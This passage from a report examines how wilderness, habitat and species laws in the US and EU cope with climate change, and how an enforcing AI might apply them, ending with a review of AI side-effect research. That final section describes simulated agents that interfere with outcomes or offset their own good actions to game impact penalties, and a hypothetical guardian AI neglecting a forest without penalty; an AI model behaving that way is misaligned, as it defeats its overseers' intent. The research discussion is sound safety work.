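The plaintiffs also dispute the facts. They photographed abundant seedlings in a grove where, they say, the agency claims sequoias are not regenerating. An enforcing AI could settle that disagreement by counting seedlings, but the count would not determine whether planting is lawful. As of April 2026, Wilderness Watch's page about the case listed no ruling.

Whitebark pine, a high-mountain tree whose seeds feed grizzly bears, is dying from beetles, warming and blister rust, a fungus that people brought from overseas. The Forest Service planned to plant it on 1,860 acres of Montana's Mission Mountains Wilderness. Wilderness Watch objected to manipulating the wilderness and predicted that rust-resistant seedlings would favour strains of rust able to overcome their resistance. The agency withdrew the whole project, saying that satellite data did not match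 conditions on the ground, so nobody decided whether the planting was legal. Forest Policy Pub's *Analyzing Reforestation Controversy* (2022) describes a public meeting where supporters of planting argued that nowhere on Earth is now free of human influence. Edward O. Wilson had objected to this kind of claim.

In *Wilderness Watch v. United States Forest Service*, Judge Molloy (2025) stopped a plan to poison 45.5 miles of streams in Montana's Absaroka-Beartooth Wilderness, overruling a magistrate judge's recommendation to approve it. Officials wanted to remove non-native rainbow trout and replace them with Yellowstone cutthroat trout. The state argued in its environmental assessment, quoted in Wired2Fish's *Judge Halts Fish Poisoning Plan in Montana Wilderness*, that warming streams were shrinking the cutthroat's habitat within its historical range.

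He held that conserving the trout was not a valid purpose under the Act, according to the law reporter ELR's summary of *Wilderness Watch v. United States Forest Service* (2025). The streams had no fish before people stocked them, so he reasoned that the wilderness had never depended on cutthroat trout. Of the three definitions of "native", he relied on historical range and gave no weight to where the trout might need to live in a warmer climate. His ruling also leaves the rainbow trout in place, so a rule against new interference can protect the results of earlier stocking.

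Dee, in a law review comment, thinks the ruling was correct and expects more like it if agencies keep relying on helicopters and large-scale poisoning. But judges have not always defined the Act's purpose so narrowly. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted that conserving bighorn sheep could be a valid purpose in Arizona's Kofa wilderness. The agency still lost because it had not shown that the sheep needed the two water tanks it had built.

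Who interprets the Act has also changed. Johnson (2026), in *Wilderness Watcher*, complains that courts increasingly avoid deciding what the Act requires and let agencies weigh wilderness against other aims. In 2024, in a case about fishing boats, the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That ruling could give judges more say over what "natural" means, even if Congress doesn't amend the Act.

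### From "primitive America" to Resist-Accept-Direct

While Congress was debating the Wilderness Act, park policy was moving towards more intervention. In 1963, after a public outcry over the shooting of elk in Yellowstone, a committee led by the zoologist A. Starker Leopold advised the Interior Secretary on wildlife in the national parks. It recommended using fire, culling and reintroductions to keep or recreate each park's plants and animals as they were when white visitors first arrived, so that a park would be a "vignette of primitive America". The committee admitted that managers could achieve only a reasonable illusion of that past.

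Howard Zahniser, the main author of the Wilderness Act, considered this a serious threat to wilderness, according to the Sierra Club's *Is Bringing New Wolves to Isle Royale National Park "Restocking the Zoo"?*. He wanted people to be "guardians, not gardeners".

Leopold's baseline is a fixed date that differs from park to park, so it has the usual problems of such dates. As on the Pacific islands, it also includes human effects, because Native Americans had burned and hunted in many of these landscapes for thousands of years.

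The Park Service later changed its definition. Its 2006 policies defined a natural condition as one that would exist without human dominance over the landscape, a hypothetical baseline like the 40% spruce cover. In 2012 another committee's report, *Revisiting Leopold*, advised managing parks for continuous change that nobody yet fully understands. The agency's director turned much of that advice into an order in December 2016, and the agency withdrew the order eight months later. In about fifty years, officials and their advisers had offered a historical scene, a hypothetical state and continuous change as the goal for parks.

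Resist-Accept-Direct, a framework that Gregor Schuurman and colleagues at the Park Service published in 2020, avoids choosing one permanent goal. Managers first describe the ecosystem and what they value in it, and then consider how it might change under several climate forecasts. They compare three responses:

- Resist: try to keep or restore the present or historical ecosystem.
- Accept: let it change without steering it.
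- Direct: steer it towards a new state that people prefer.

They then choose a response for each place, monitor the result, and reconsider as conditions change. A manager might resist change for twenty years and then accept it. In the spruce reserve, resisting might mean stopping the pumps and planting spruce for as long as seedlings survived. Accepting would mean letting birch and pine take over, and directing would mean planting oak from the south.

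In 2022 Zachary Feiner and colleagues described how the framework applies to lakes in Wisconsin, where warming favours bass over walleye, a popular food fish. In lakes that may stay cool enough, managers can stock walleye and limit the catch. In others, they can let bass take over or promote bass fishing. The framework helps in Wisconsin because the state can divide its effort among thousands of lakes.

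Managers have less freedom in wilderness areas. In *RAD Decisions in rad landscapes*, Hefty, Rushing and colleagues (2025) apply the resist-accept-direct (RAD) framework to whitebark pine and find that climate change and the Wilderness Act both complicate decisions about where to restore it. They warn that losing the tree could destabilise high-mountain communities and harm Native American food traditions and cultural ties. Accepting change fits the Act's term "untrammeled" most easily, while resisting it may be the only way to preserve "natural conditions". Directing change is the hardest to reconcile with either term.

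The framework is sensible guidance for managers, but it would be far too loose as a permanent rule for an AI to enforce, because almost any outcome could count as one of the three responses. The owners of the pumps would certainly argue for acceptance. The drafters would have to specify who could choose a response, on what evidence, and whether the choice affected anyone's liability.

### Private promises that outlive their purpose

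A conservation easement is a permanent restriction on private land. The owner gives up certain uses, such as building houses, and a charity (usually called a land trust) or a public agency gains the right to enforce the limits against that owner and every later one. In the United States, a donor can claim a federal tax deduction only if the restriction is perpetual. The deed usually states a purpose and lists forbidden and permitted uses.

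In 2007 Adena Rissman and colleagues reported a survey of staff responsible for 119 easements held by The Nature Conservancy. About 80% of the easements aimed to protect species or communities on the site. But 85% allowed some new structures, subdivision, or residential or commercial use, so drafters had already compromised before any change in climate. A 2015 study by Rissman, Jessica Owley and others, *Adapting Conservation Easements to Climate Change*, drew on 269 easements and interviews with 73 employees of conservation organisations. Only 2% of the easements mentioned climate change, although most of the employees were concerned about it.

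If the spruce reserve were private land under an easement "to protect spruce forest", the owner could ask a court to end the restriction once warming had eliminated the spruce. Federal tax rules allow this when an unexpected change makes the conservation purpose "impossible or impractical", and the land trust must then spend its share of any sale on similar conservation. Like the earlier fine that ended when the forest did, this rule gives the owner a reason to speed the loss of the spruce. A purpose such as "natural and open land" would still apply without the spruce, but it might not stop an owner from draining the soil. The 2015 study found that listing several purposes helps protect an easement from termination but complicates decisions when the purposes conflict.

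The parties can often amend an easement by agreement, within limits that vary by state. In Maine, a court must approve any change that materially weakens the protection, in a case that includes the state's attorney general. In *Bjork v. Draper* (Illinois, 2008), the court accepted that a land trust and an owner could amend their easement, but struck down amendments that conflicted with the protection it promised. Some scholars also want courts to use *cy pres*, a doctrine from charity law that lets a judge replace an impossible purpose with the nearest possible one, so a judge might substitute pine forest for spruce. Reported disputes mostly concern driveways, buildings and subdivisions, so they provide little evidence about how judges would treat a habitat that has moved.

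Judges also differ in how they treat unclear words. In 2016 Virginia's Supreme Court considered an easement on a farm where the owner was building a creamery and tasting room. The court followed an old common-law principle and resolved doubts about the restrictions in favour of the owner's freedom to use the land, and the owner largely won. New York's judges instead interpret the forever wild clause according to its purpose. An AI applying the words "wild" or "natural" would need instructions on which approach to follow.

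### How much the words did

These rules have lasted for very different reasons:

| Words | Main interpreter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Wild forest lands", 1885 statute | Legislators and the Forest Commission | The state was authorising timber sales within two years |
| The same words plus a timber ban, 1894 constitution | Judges, with voters able to add exceptions | The 1930 test still applies, but judges dispute its limits |
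| "Untrammeled", 1964 Act | Agencies, and judges when somebody sues | The basic meaning has held, but exceptions vary by case |
| "Natural", park policy since 1963 | Park Service officials | The goal changed several times |
| Purposes in easements | Land trusts, then state judges | The words stay fixed, but how strictly they bind depends on the state |

The two New York rows are close to an experiment because both rules used the same words about wild forest. The protection failed within two years when ordinary legislation could override it. The comparison is imperfect, because the convention also added the timber ban, but a ban that the legislature could repeal would probably have lasted no longer than the 1885 promise.

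The most stable words name things that people do, such as selling land, cutting timber or driving a motor vehicle. Nobody needs a climate model to apply them. Words for a desired condition changed much more, and "natural" changed most. "Untrammeled" falls between these groups. It describes a condition that depends on what people do, so warming alone has not forced anyone to redefine it. Keeping land untrammeled can, however, require managers to let a species disappear.

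The wording also limited how far interpreters could depart from it. The judges in the snowmobile case argued only about how much damage was too much, and none suggested that the state could sell the forest. On Isle Royale, the word "untrammeled" helped to limit the wolf introductions to five years, though it did not prevent them.

New York's amendments probably also helped. Because voters could approve a highway by adding a sentence to the constitution, judges had less reason to interpret "wild" as allowing roads. EU lawmakers instead wrote an exception for climate change into their restoration law in advance, and some designers of long-lived AI guardians would store an interpreter with the rule.

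Citizens' groups brought both New York cases, the second against the department responsible for looking after the preserve. The department had built the trails between 2012 and 2014, but the final ruling came only in 2021. An AI that both managed a reserve and judged its own management would have no such opponent unless the drafters gave someone else the right to challenge it and access to its records.

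## Legal lists of habitats and species, and their exceptions for climate change

New York's judges decided project by project what "wild forest lands" meant. European lawmakers tried to leave judges less to interpret by listing what they wanted to protect. The Habitats Directive of 1992, which binds every EU country, names more than 200 habitat types, from sea caves to mountain spruce forest on acid soil, and hundreds of animals and plants.

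### Listed habitats at named sites

Each country proposes sites where the listed habitats or species occur. Once the European Commission has accepted a site, the country must designate it and look after it. These sites and a parallel set for birds make up the Natura 2000 network. *Restore Now, Destroy Later*, a legal analysis by Hildt (2025) for the environmental law charity ClientEarth, puts the network's land area at nearly 785,000 square kilometres. Each country must take steps to stop the habitats in its sites from deteriorating. It may approve a project that damages a site only if there are reasons of overriding public interest, no alternative exists, and the country compensates for the damage elsewhere.

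The Directive's goal is "favourable conservation status". A habitat type has this status when its natural range and the area it covers are stable or growing, when the structure and functions it needs in the long run exist and will probably continue, and when its typical species are doing well. Officials assess the type across a region of the country, so one site in poor condition need not change the result. But if every spruce forest in the region were losing cover as fast as the invented reserve would without pumps, the type would fail even if people had done nothing to harm the forests, because the definition makes no allowance for the cause of the loss.

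The duty to prevent deterioration at each site apparently has no exception for climate change either. In a 2005 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may have to counter natural developments as well as human damage. That duty would seem to cover a spruce forest drying out in a warmer climate, although Hildt notes that the Court has not yet ruled directly on damage caused by climate change.

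### Removing a site whose habitat has gone

The Directive lets the Commission consider removing a site where "natural developments" justify it, but its drafters did not say whether human-caused warming counts as natural. The Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to the question in *Cascina Tre Pini Ss v Ministero dell'Ambiente e della Tutela del Territorio*, a case about an Italian estate. According to Courthouse News, the Commission added the estate to a protected area in the Ticino valley in 2004, while Lombardy officials were approving commercial and industrial development nearby and Milan's Malpensa airport was planning to expand. The owner argued that the land had degraded so far that protecting it no longer made sense. According to the judgment's heading, Italian law let officials start a review of a site's status but gave landowners no right to ask for one.

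The Court ruled in 2014 that a country must propose removing a site that has become irretrievably unsuitable for the Directive's purposes, provided the authorities had complied with their duties to protect it. If they had neglected the site, they first had to repair it. Continuing to restrict land that has become unsuitable could violate the owner's right to property (European Sources Online, *Judgment in Case C-301/12*, 2014). The owner has to prove that the site can no longer contribute to the Directive's purposes (Mondaq, *ECJ Rules That Natura 2000 Sites Are Not Carved In Stone*).

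That condition would remove most of the incentive for the pumps' owners to destroy the spruce faster. Under the Court's test, a forest that died because officials tolerated illegal pumping would not qualify for removal until they had tried to restore it.

A second ruling, in 2017, concerned a Dutch site on the Haringvliet estuary. The government had included a polder (reclaimed farmland) because it could become tidal habitat. It later decided that the rest of the site would be enough and asked the Commission to remove the polder. The Court struck down the Commission's approval because nobody had shown that including the polder had been a scientific mistake, and a change of plan did not justify shrinking the site.

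Together, the rulings give an enforcing AI a fairly clear procedure for the reserve. It would defend the spruce until recovery was impossible, then propose lifting the protection. But it would have no replacement protection to propose, so if the birch and pine that followed the spruce matched no listed habitat type and sheltered no listed species, the valley would be unprotected while the new forest was establishing itself.

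### Good condition and enough area

The EU added deadlines and a duty to repair damage in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Nature Restoration Regulation. It defines an ecosystem almost exactly as the Convention on Biological Diversity does, but adds fungi and states that the term includes habitat types, the habitats of species, and species populations. The definition still sets no fixed size for an ecosystem, but the obligations mostly apply to listed habitat types, which surveyors can map.

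An area is in "good condition" when its structure, functions and typical species reflect the integrity, stability and resilience needed for "its long-term maintenance". Countries must have restoration measures in place on at least 30% of the listed habitat area that is not in good condition by 2030, at least 60% by 2040 and at least 90% by 2050. The 2030 target counts only areas whose condition is known, so a country that has 600 square kilometres of damaged habitat but has surveyed only half of it must start work on 90 square kilometres instead of 180. Better monitoring, which an AI would bring, therefore increases a government's obligations. The Regulation limits the advantage of leaving habitat unsurveyed by requiring countries to know the condition of 90% of the listed area by 2030 and all of it by 2040.

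Even without pumps, the changing climate would stop the valley's spruce forest from regenerating in about year 88, so the forest hardly has the resilience for long-term maintenance that the definition requires. An assessor could reasonably conclude that no spruce forest there could ever be in good condition again, which would make the duty to restore it impossible to fulfil.

The "favourable reference area" is the minimum area of a habitat type that a country needs to keep the type and its typical species viable in the long run, within their natural range. It does not fix where each patch must be, so it gives countries some flexibility as the climate changes. Suppose a country has 3,000 square kilometres of mountain spruce forest and needs 4,000. It must have measures in place to re-establish at least 300 of the missing 1,000 by 2030, at least 600 by 2040 and all of them by 2050. When officials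 calculate the area, they must consider both historical records and projected changes in climate, and they must identify the places that will suit the habitat best as conditions change. They could therefore put the extra forest uphill or further north.

This is one of the few laws in force that require officials to use both historical and projected conditions, but it gives no rule for combining them. If records showed 5,000 square kilometres of spruce in 1800 and models projected suitable conditions for 2,000 in 2100, two honest officials could set very different reference areas.

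### Balancing losses across a region

Outside Natura 2000, Article 4(13) of the Regulation allows a country with no alternative to apply the ban on deterioration to a habitat type across a whole biogeographical region, a large zone such as the Alpine or the Atlantic. Breaches are then judged by region instead of by site, so losses in one place can be made up in another. A country that spans several regions, such as France, must make up losses within each one, whereas the Netherlands lies in a single region.

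The pumps in the reserve reduced spruce cover by ten percentage points across 400 square kilometres, a loss equal to 40 square kilometres of spruce. Under regional accounting, the government could allow this loss and plant elsewhere. Hildt argues that the government should follow the Commission's guidance for Natura 2000, under which compensation should normally be well above one for one, close to the damage, and in place before the damage happens. At two to one, the government would need 80 square kilometres of new spruce forest in a region that suits spruce less every decade. She also calculates that a country could use regional accounting in this way on no more than 10% of its listed habitat, because the other 90% must reach good condition where it is.

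Countries had to tell the Commission by 19 February 2025 if they meant to use this option. Sixteen did, including France, Germany and Poland, but not Italy or Spain. An AI could easily keep regional accounts, but once an old forest and a young plantation of the same type both counted as being in good condition, it would have no reason to prefer the old forest, because the accounts leave out the forest's history, which concerns Eric Katz.

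### "Unavoidable" and "directly"

Outside Natura 2000, the Regulation exempts "unavoidable habitat transformations which are directly caused by climate change" from the duties to keep improving an area and to prevent its deterioration. Similar exceptions cover natural disasters, acts of countries outside the EU, and projects of overriding public interest that have no less damaging alternative. The Regulation presumes that renewable energy serves such an interest. If the pumps fed a hydroelectric plant, the government might escape responsibility for the dead spruce without invoking the climate exception, although Hildt considers the presumption open to challenge.

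Inside Natura 2000, the same exception excuses a country from its duties under the Regulation, but not from the Habitats Directive's older duty to prevent deterioration, which has no climate exception. If the site's boundary ran through the middle of the spruce valley, the same drought could kill trees on both sides, and the country would be accountable only for the loss inside the site.

To apply the clause to the reserve, an AI would have to decide what share of the 30 lost points of cover was unavoidable and came directly from climate change. That is the whole attribution problem, in two adverbs' worth of text. Warming alone would have taken 20 points (only 5 at the model's lowest estimate), pumping alone 3, and the two together the other 7. The government's liability then depends on how a court reads the clause:

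| Reading of the clause | Points of cover exempt | Points the government answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt only where climate is the sole cause, and the pumps lowered the water under the whole forest | 0 | 30 |
| Exempt what warming alone would have taken, if the government can prove it | 5 | 25 |
| The same, using the model's best estimate | 20 | 10 |
| Exempt everything except what pumping alone would have taken | 27 | 3 |
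| Exempt everything unless a challenger can prove that the pumps were responsible | 30 | 0 |

Hildt favours a reading close to the first row. She thinks the country must prove the cause, and that the exception covers only damage caused purely by the climate. On her reading, if monoculture planting had made a forest more vulnerable to warming, the government could not use the exception, because it could have changed the planting. She relies on the principle that courts interpret exceptions to EU law strictly. This is a campaigning charity's reading, though, and the legal text contains "directly" but not "solely". Where damage comes partly from abroad, Hildt suggests a country would be responsible for its own share, which is closer to the third row.

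"Directly" is also hard to apply to a chain of events. Hot, dry summers weaken spruce, bark beetles breed faster in the heat and attack the weakened trees, and foresters fell the infested stands to slow the outbreak. An AI could treat the beetles as an effect of warming or as a separate cause that foresters should have controlled. Almost nothing in a forest dies of heat alone, so under a strict reading the exception would cover very little.

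Whether a change is "unavoidable" depends on what people could have done about it. Suppose that thinning the trees and watering the slopes would have saved 10 of the 20 points lost to warming. Hildt argues that a country can't rely on the exception if reasonable steps would have avoided or reduced the change. Other lawyers have suggested that obeying the EU's climate laws should be enough, but she treats that as a minimum and expects measures to adapt the site as well. Neither position limits how much a reasonable step can cost. A rich society with capable machines could in principle irrigate a mountainside for a century, so the exception would cover fewer changes as technology improved, and an enforcing AI might order ever more elaborate measures to keep the spruce alive.

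According to Hildt, the Commission's 2013 guidelines on climate change and Natura 2000 do not directly address the question. A newer draft, not yet public when she wrote, would not excuse predictable natural deterioration caused by climate change. If that approach carried over to the Regulation, an AI that correctly predicted in year ten that the spruce would decline would have made the decline predictable. The government would then lose the excuse and be liable for all of the decline.

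The exception covers only deterioration. Countries still have a separate duty to bring 90% of each listed type into good condition and to reach the reference area, so a country that lost its lower spruce forests to warming would have to find room for the type elsewhere. In forests outside the list, countries must improve indicators such as dead wood and the number of forest birds, but they are also excused if they fail because of unavoidable change directly caused by the climate.

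### The first national plans

Countries had to send the Commission draft restoration plans by 1 September 2026. Seven met the deadline (Austria, Bulgaria, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain), according to Eunews' *Twenty EU countries do not have a draft of the Nature Restoration* (2026). Officials in Brussels said they would rather help the other twenty finish than take them to court. France submitted its draft on 9 October, bringing the total to at least eight. Romania's environment ministry gave no date when journalists asked, according to Gândul's *România, restantă în fața Comisiei Europene*.

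The plans may show little about how governments will use the climate clause. Governments must explain in them how climate scenarios affect the choice of sites, but the Regulation does not require a list of the habitats they expect to lose. The European Commission's standard form has only an optional space for this, according to Hildt. She argues that governments should still report any losses they can foresee. Otherwise nobody could check a claim made in 2045 against what the government expected in 2026, and an enforcing AI would need that record to detect an excuse invented afterwards.

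The drafts are also imprecise about quantities. *Nature restoration plan seeks to reverse biodiversity decline in the State* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland expects to have between 476 and 2,039 square kilometres under restoration by 2050. The French draft leaves out its section on free-flowing rivers until a revision due in 2031, according to *66 700 hectares à restaurer en mer* (2026). The Commission will publish its observations on each draft but will not formally approve the final plans, according to Gândul. The European Commission's *EU countries submit draft plans on restoring nature* (2026) says that countries can review and update them. That flexibility suits a 24-year plan, but a machine checking compliance would be measuring governments against targets they could keep revising.

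### Native trees

The Regulation counts a tree species as native within its natural range, "past or present", and its dispersal potential. This covers the area the species occupies naturally or could occupy without "direct or indirect introduction or care by humans", so it excludes areas the species could reach only with human help.

Whether the oaks that a forester planted in the spruce reserve count as native depends on time limits that the definition lacks. Pollen showed that oak grew there 6,000 years ago. Since the definition doesn't limit how far back "past" extends, an AI applying it literally could call oak native on that evidence alone. Without the pollen, oak's status would depend on whether it could arrive unaided from the south. It could, in about 1,500 years, and the definition sets no time limit for that either.

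The definition does settle one earlier puzzle. It applies to the species in a place, not to each tree, so an AI would not have to trace the ancestry of every oak. If oak is native to the valley, a planted oak counts as native too. If it is not, a jay that carries off a planted tree's acorn does not make the species native, because the definition includes the word "indirect".

The label "native" affects two obligations. Countries must show improvement in at least six of seven forest measures, one of which is the share of forests dominated by native trees. The EU also wants people to plant three billion additional trees by 2030, and countries must give priority to native species. They may use other species "in very specific cases and conditions" where those species suit the site and make it more resilient to climate change. The definition of "native" stays strict, while a separate exception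 allows some assisted migration. This is better for machine enforcement than loosening the definition, because a machine can count the exceptions and detect when they become normal practice.

### What counts as habitat in the United States

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 lists species instead of habitat types. Federal agencies, mainly the Fish and Wildlife Service, must usually designate "critical habitat" for a listed species. Other agencies may not destroy it through projects they fund, permit or carry out. For species that must move with the climate, the key provision allows officials to include land where the species does not live if that land is essential for its conservation.

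In *Weyerhaeuser v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether land can be a species' habitat if the species could not live there now. The dusky gopher frog breeds in ponds that dry out for part of the year and lives in the open pine woods around them. By 2001 the only known population was about 100 frogs at one pond in Mississippi. The Service designated about 1,500 acres (six square kilometres) in Louisiana as critical habitat, though nobody had seen the frog there since 1965. The land had excellent ponds, but a timber company had planted dense pine that the frog could not live in. The company argued that habitat must be a place where the species could survive now. The Service argued that land needing some restoration could qualify.

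The Court ruled unanimously that critical habitat must first be habitat, and left the meaning of "habitat" to a lower court. The parties settled before that court decided, and the Service gave up the designation.

In December 2020 the agencies defined habitat as a setting that "currently or periodically" contained what a species needed for at least one of its life processes. They withdrew the definition in June 2022, under a new president, arguing that it could prevent them from protecting land that did not yet support a species but could after restoration or as the climate changed.

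Other rules on critical habitat changed as well. Suppose a rare crossbill lives only in spruce, and the grassy slope above the invented reserve will suit spruce in fifty years. Whether officials could protect the slope would have depended on the year in which they tried:

| Year | What changed | The grassy slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Officials may designate unoccupied land without first showing that occupied land is inadequate | Possible, if essential to the bird |
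| 2018 | The Supreme Court requires critical habitat to be habitat | Unclear |
| 2019 | Unoccupied land must already have at least one feature the species needs | Unlikely |
| 2020 | "Habitat" must support the species currently or periodically | No |
| 2022 | The agencies withdraw the 2020 definition | Unlikely, because the 2019 rule remains |
| 2024 | The agencies remove the 2019 limits on unoccupied land | Possible again |
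| 2025 | The agencies propose to restore much of the 2019 text | Unlikely if the proposal takes effect |

The 2019 text also let officials decline to designate habitat if the threats to it came "solely" from causes that the Act's review of federal projects could not address, such as melting glaciers and rising seas. Like the EU's exception, this rule depended on a finding that climate change was the only cause, but here the finding could prevent habitat from being protected in the first place.

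In April 2025 the agencies also proposed to delete their definition of "harm". Since 1975 the rules had counted serious damage to habitat as harm if it killed or injured protected animals, and the Supreme Court had upheld that definition in 1995. Without it, draining a forest where the crossbills nested might be legal as long as nobody shot or trapped the birds.

A 2023 rule, by contrast, made it easier to move species outside their historical range. The Act allows officials to release an "experimental" population, which is less protected than usual, outside a species' current range. Before 2023, the site normally had to lie within the species' probable historical range, unless its main habitat there was irreversibly altered or destroyed. Officials used that exception to release nine Guam kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll in 2024, thousands of kilometres from the native forests where snakes had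 wiped the species out. The 2023 rule dropped the reference to historical range, so officials can act while a species still has some habitat left. Experimental status resembles the neutral status suggested for the planted oaks, since the animals are treated as neither intruders nor fully protected residents.

### When the definition keeps changing

Over the nine years in the American table, neither the frog's needs nor the relevant words of the Act changed. The changes in the table mostly followed presidential elections. If a permanent rule had required an AI to apply the current official meaning of "habitat", the AI would have reversed itself on the same slope several times. If the rule had instead used the 2020 wording, the slope would have stayed unprotected permanently, even though the government kept that definition for only about eighteen months.

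Europe's lists have been steadier, partly because changing the Habitats Directive needs agreement among many governments, but this may not last. In November 2026 the Commission put a review of the Habitats and Birds Directives into its programme for 2027, according to the European Environmental Bureau, a coalition that opposes the review (*Von der Leyen’s Commission threatens to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition*, 2026). Three weeks later the European Parliament voted by 376 to 268 for a position that would require the Commission to revise both laws in 2027, the coalition reports (*Weber’s EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right’s help*, 2026). The position becomes law only if national governments agree.

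The Nature Restoration Regulation suggests a more useful division, in which the Commission can update the lists of habitat types and the methods for measuring them as science improves, but only the full legislature can change the targets and exceptions. Drafters of a permanent rule could go further by fixing who may alter each part and requiring the AI to judge past damage by the definition in force when it happened. If a later government narrowed the definition of harm, an owner who had already drained the crossbills' forest would still be judged by the earlier one.

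## Experiments with AI systems that must judge environmental change

The EU's restoration law excuses some habitat changes "directly caused by climate change" but gives no method for measuring how much of a change the climate caused. Researchers who train AI systems face a simpler version of this problem. They may want a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, and they can't list everything else it should leave alone. One remedy is to penalise the robot for any change beyond its task. To do that fairly, they must separate the changes the robot caused from those that would have happened anyway.

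### Three baselines for a simulated agent

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into a baseline and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, worked with agents (programs that choose actions) in small worlds made of squares. At each step t, an agent receives

reward − β × d(s(t), b(t))

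where s(t) is the present state of the world, b(t) is the baseline, d is the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Let s(t; k) stand for the state the world would have reached at step t if the agent had acted as it did up to step k and then done nothing. The three baselines are:

- Starting state: b(t) = s(0), the world as the agent found it.
- Inaction: b(t) = s(t; 0), the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
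- Stepwise inaction: b(t) = s(t; t − 1), the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt. An eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so agents penalised against that baseline generally knocked the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. Agents with no penalty mostly left it alone, so the penalty had caused this behaviour, which the team calls interference. It disappeared with the other two baselines, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

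The inaction baseline failed a different test, in which a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Many agents therefore lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break, which the team calls offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes each action only once.

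Penalizing an agent only once for each effect can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The team therefore simulated two worlds into the future, one where the agent had just acted and one where it had not, with the agent doing nothing more in either, and compared the results.

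In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested agents that lost points for every square that differed from the starting state, in a world that changes by itself. Dots spread and die according to simple rules, and squares called spawners keep producing new dots at random. The agents destroyed newly formed patterns, and where spawners stood in empty ground, they tended to destroy the spawners too. Birches that keep seeding a warming spruce valley resemble the spawners, and an AI penalized for any difference from the original survey would have a reason to fell even the birches outside the boundary.

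### The baselines in the spruce reserve

None of these researchers applied the baselines to a real habitat. The following calculation, made for this report, extends their method to an invented reserve where spruce cover fell from 60% to 30% in fifty years. Warming alone would have reduced it to 40%. "Doing nothing" here means that nobody runs the forbidden project.

| Baseline | What the AI compares with the present 30% | Loss it attributes to the project |
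|---|---|---|
| Starting state, s(0) | The survey at designation, 60% | 30 points |
| Inaction, s(50; 0) | The reserve if the project had never begun, 40% | 10 points |
| Stepwise inaction, s(50; 49) | The reserve if the pumps had stopped for the past year only, 30.2% | 0.2 points for that year |

Measuring from the starting state makes the owners responsible for the 20 points lost to the climate. Over fifty years, the stepwise baseline attributes the same 10 points of loss to the pumps as the inaction baseline, but only if someone adds up the individual losses. If the breach test ignored losses below half a point a year, pumping would never count as a breach, as under a shifting baseline.

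Slow deaths are harder to attribute. If a spruce takes ten years to die after its roots dry out, stopping the pumps for one year saves no trees in that year. The AI would attribute none of these deaths to the project in any year unless it simulated the forest at least a decade ahead.

The experiments also differ from enforcement because a simulated agent is penalised for its own actions, and its program defines what doing nothing means. A habitat rule mostly concerns what other people do. They may hide their pumps, and their lawyers could dispute what would have happened without the project. If the owners would otherwise have drilled a legal well that reduced spruce by 4 points, the illegal project would be responsible for only 6 of the 10 points lost.

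An enforcing AI that plants seedlings or culls deer also changes the reserve. To judge its own acts, it would need another baseline in which the owners carry on as before and the AI does nothing.

### Undoing damage, and neglecting a duty

The DeepMind researchers changed their recommendation two years later. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagined an agent that must open a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline rewards closing the door because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

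A similar problem could arise in a reserve if builders are allowed to dig a cable trench that will drain a bog unless they refill the trench. An AI using the stepwise baseline would penalize them on the first day for the future loss of the bog and give them no reason to refill the trench afterwards.

The 2020 paper also formally defines interference as departing from the default course of action for any purpose other than the task. Its method rewards agents for keeping future tasks possible and uses the default to filter out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In the sushi world, agents without the filter interfered once per episode, and agents with it never did. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the filter reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05. The proof that the method avoids interference covers only worlds where every action has one certain result, so it does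 not apply to forests.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that no existing baseline correctly distinguishes the effects an agent should undo from those it should leave in place. An agent should reverse the side effects of the steps it took towards its goal, such as an open door, but not the goal itself, such as a rescued vase. They suggest using a causal diagram to tell these apart, though they don't know how to extend this to tasks without a clear end.

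Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that reversing an old change can do serious harm if others have come to depend on it. Suppose the owners illegally dug a pond in year five, and by year eighty it holds the region's last newts. An AI using the inaction baseline would order them to fill it in. Naiff and Goel think undoing a change soon after it happens is often desirable. Following their reasoning, a habitat rule could require owners to reverse recent damage automatically, but require the AI to survey what lives at the site before it orders them to reverse an older change.

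Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent driving a car stops acting, the car crashes, so almost anything the agent does looks safe by comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for its robot partly because inaction then carries no penalty. That is reasonable for a household helper, but it would excuse neglect by an ecosystem's guardian. An AI that had put out every small fire for a century could stop one summer, let the accumulated fuel burn down the forest, and incur no penalty.

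An alternative is to judge the guardian by what people would have done in its place. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy whose baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. For a reserve, the baseline would then be management by competent rangers rather than no intervention. The paper also notes that side-effect researchers use baselines to measure impact, whereas this one measures how well the agent has done. A guardian probably needs both, since a careful AI can avoid altering a forest and still fail to protect it.

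### One simulated forest or a thousand

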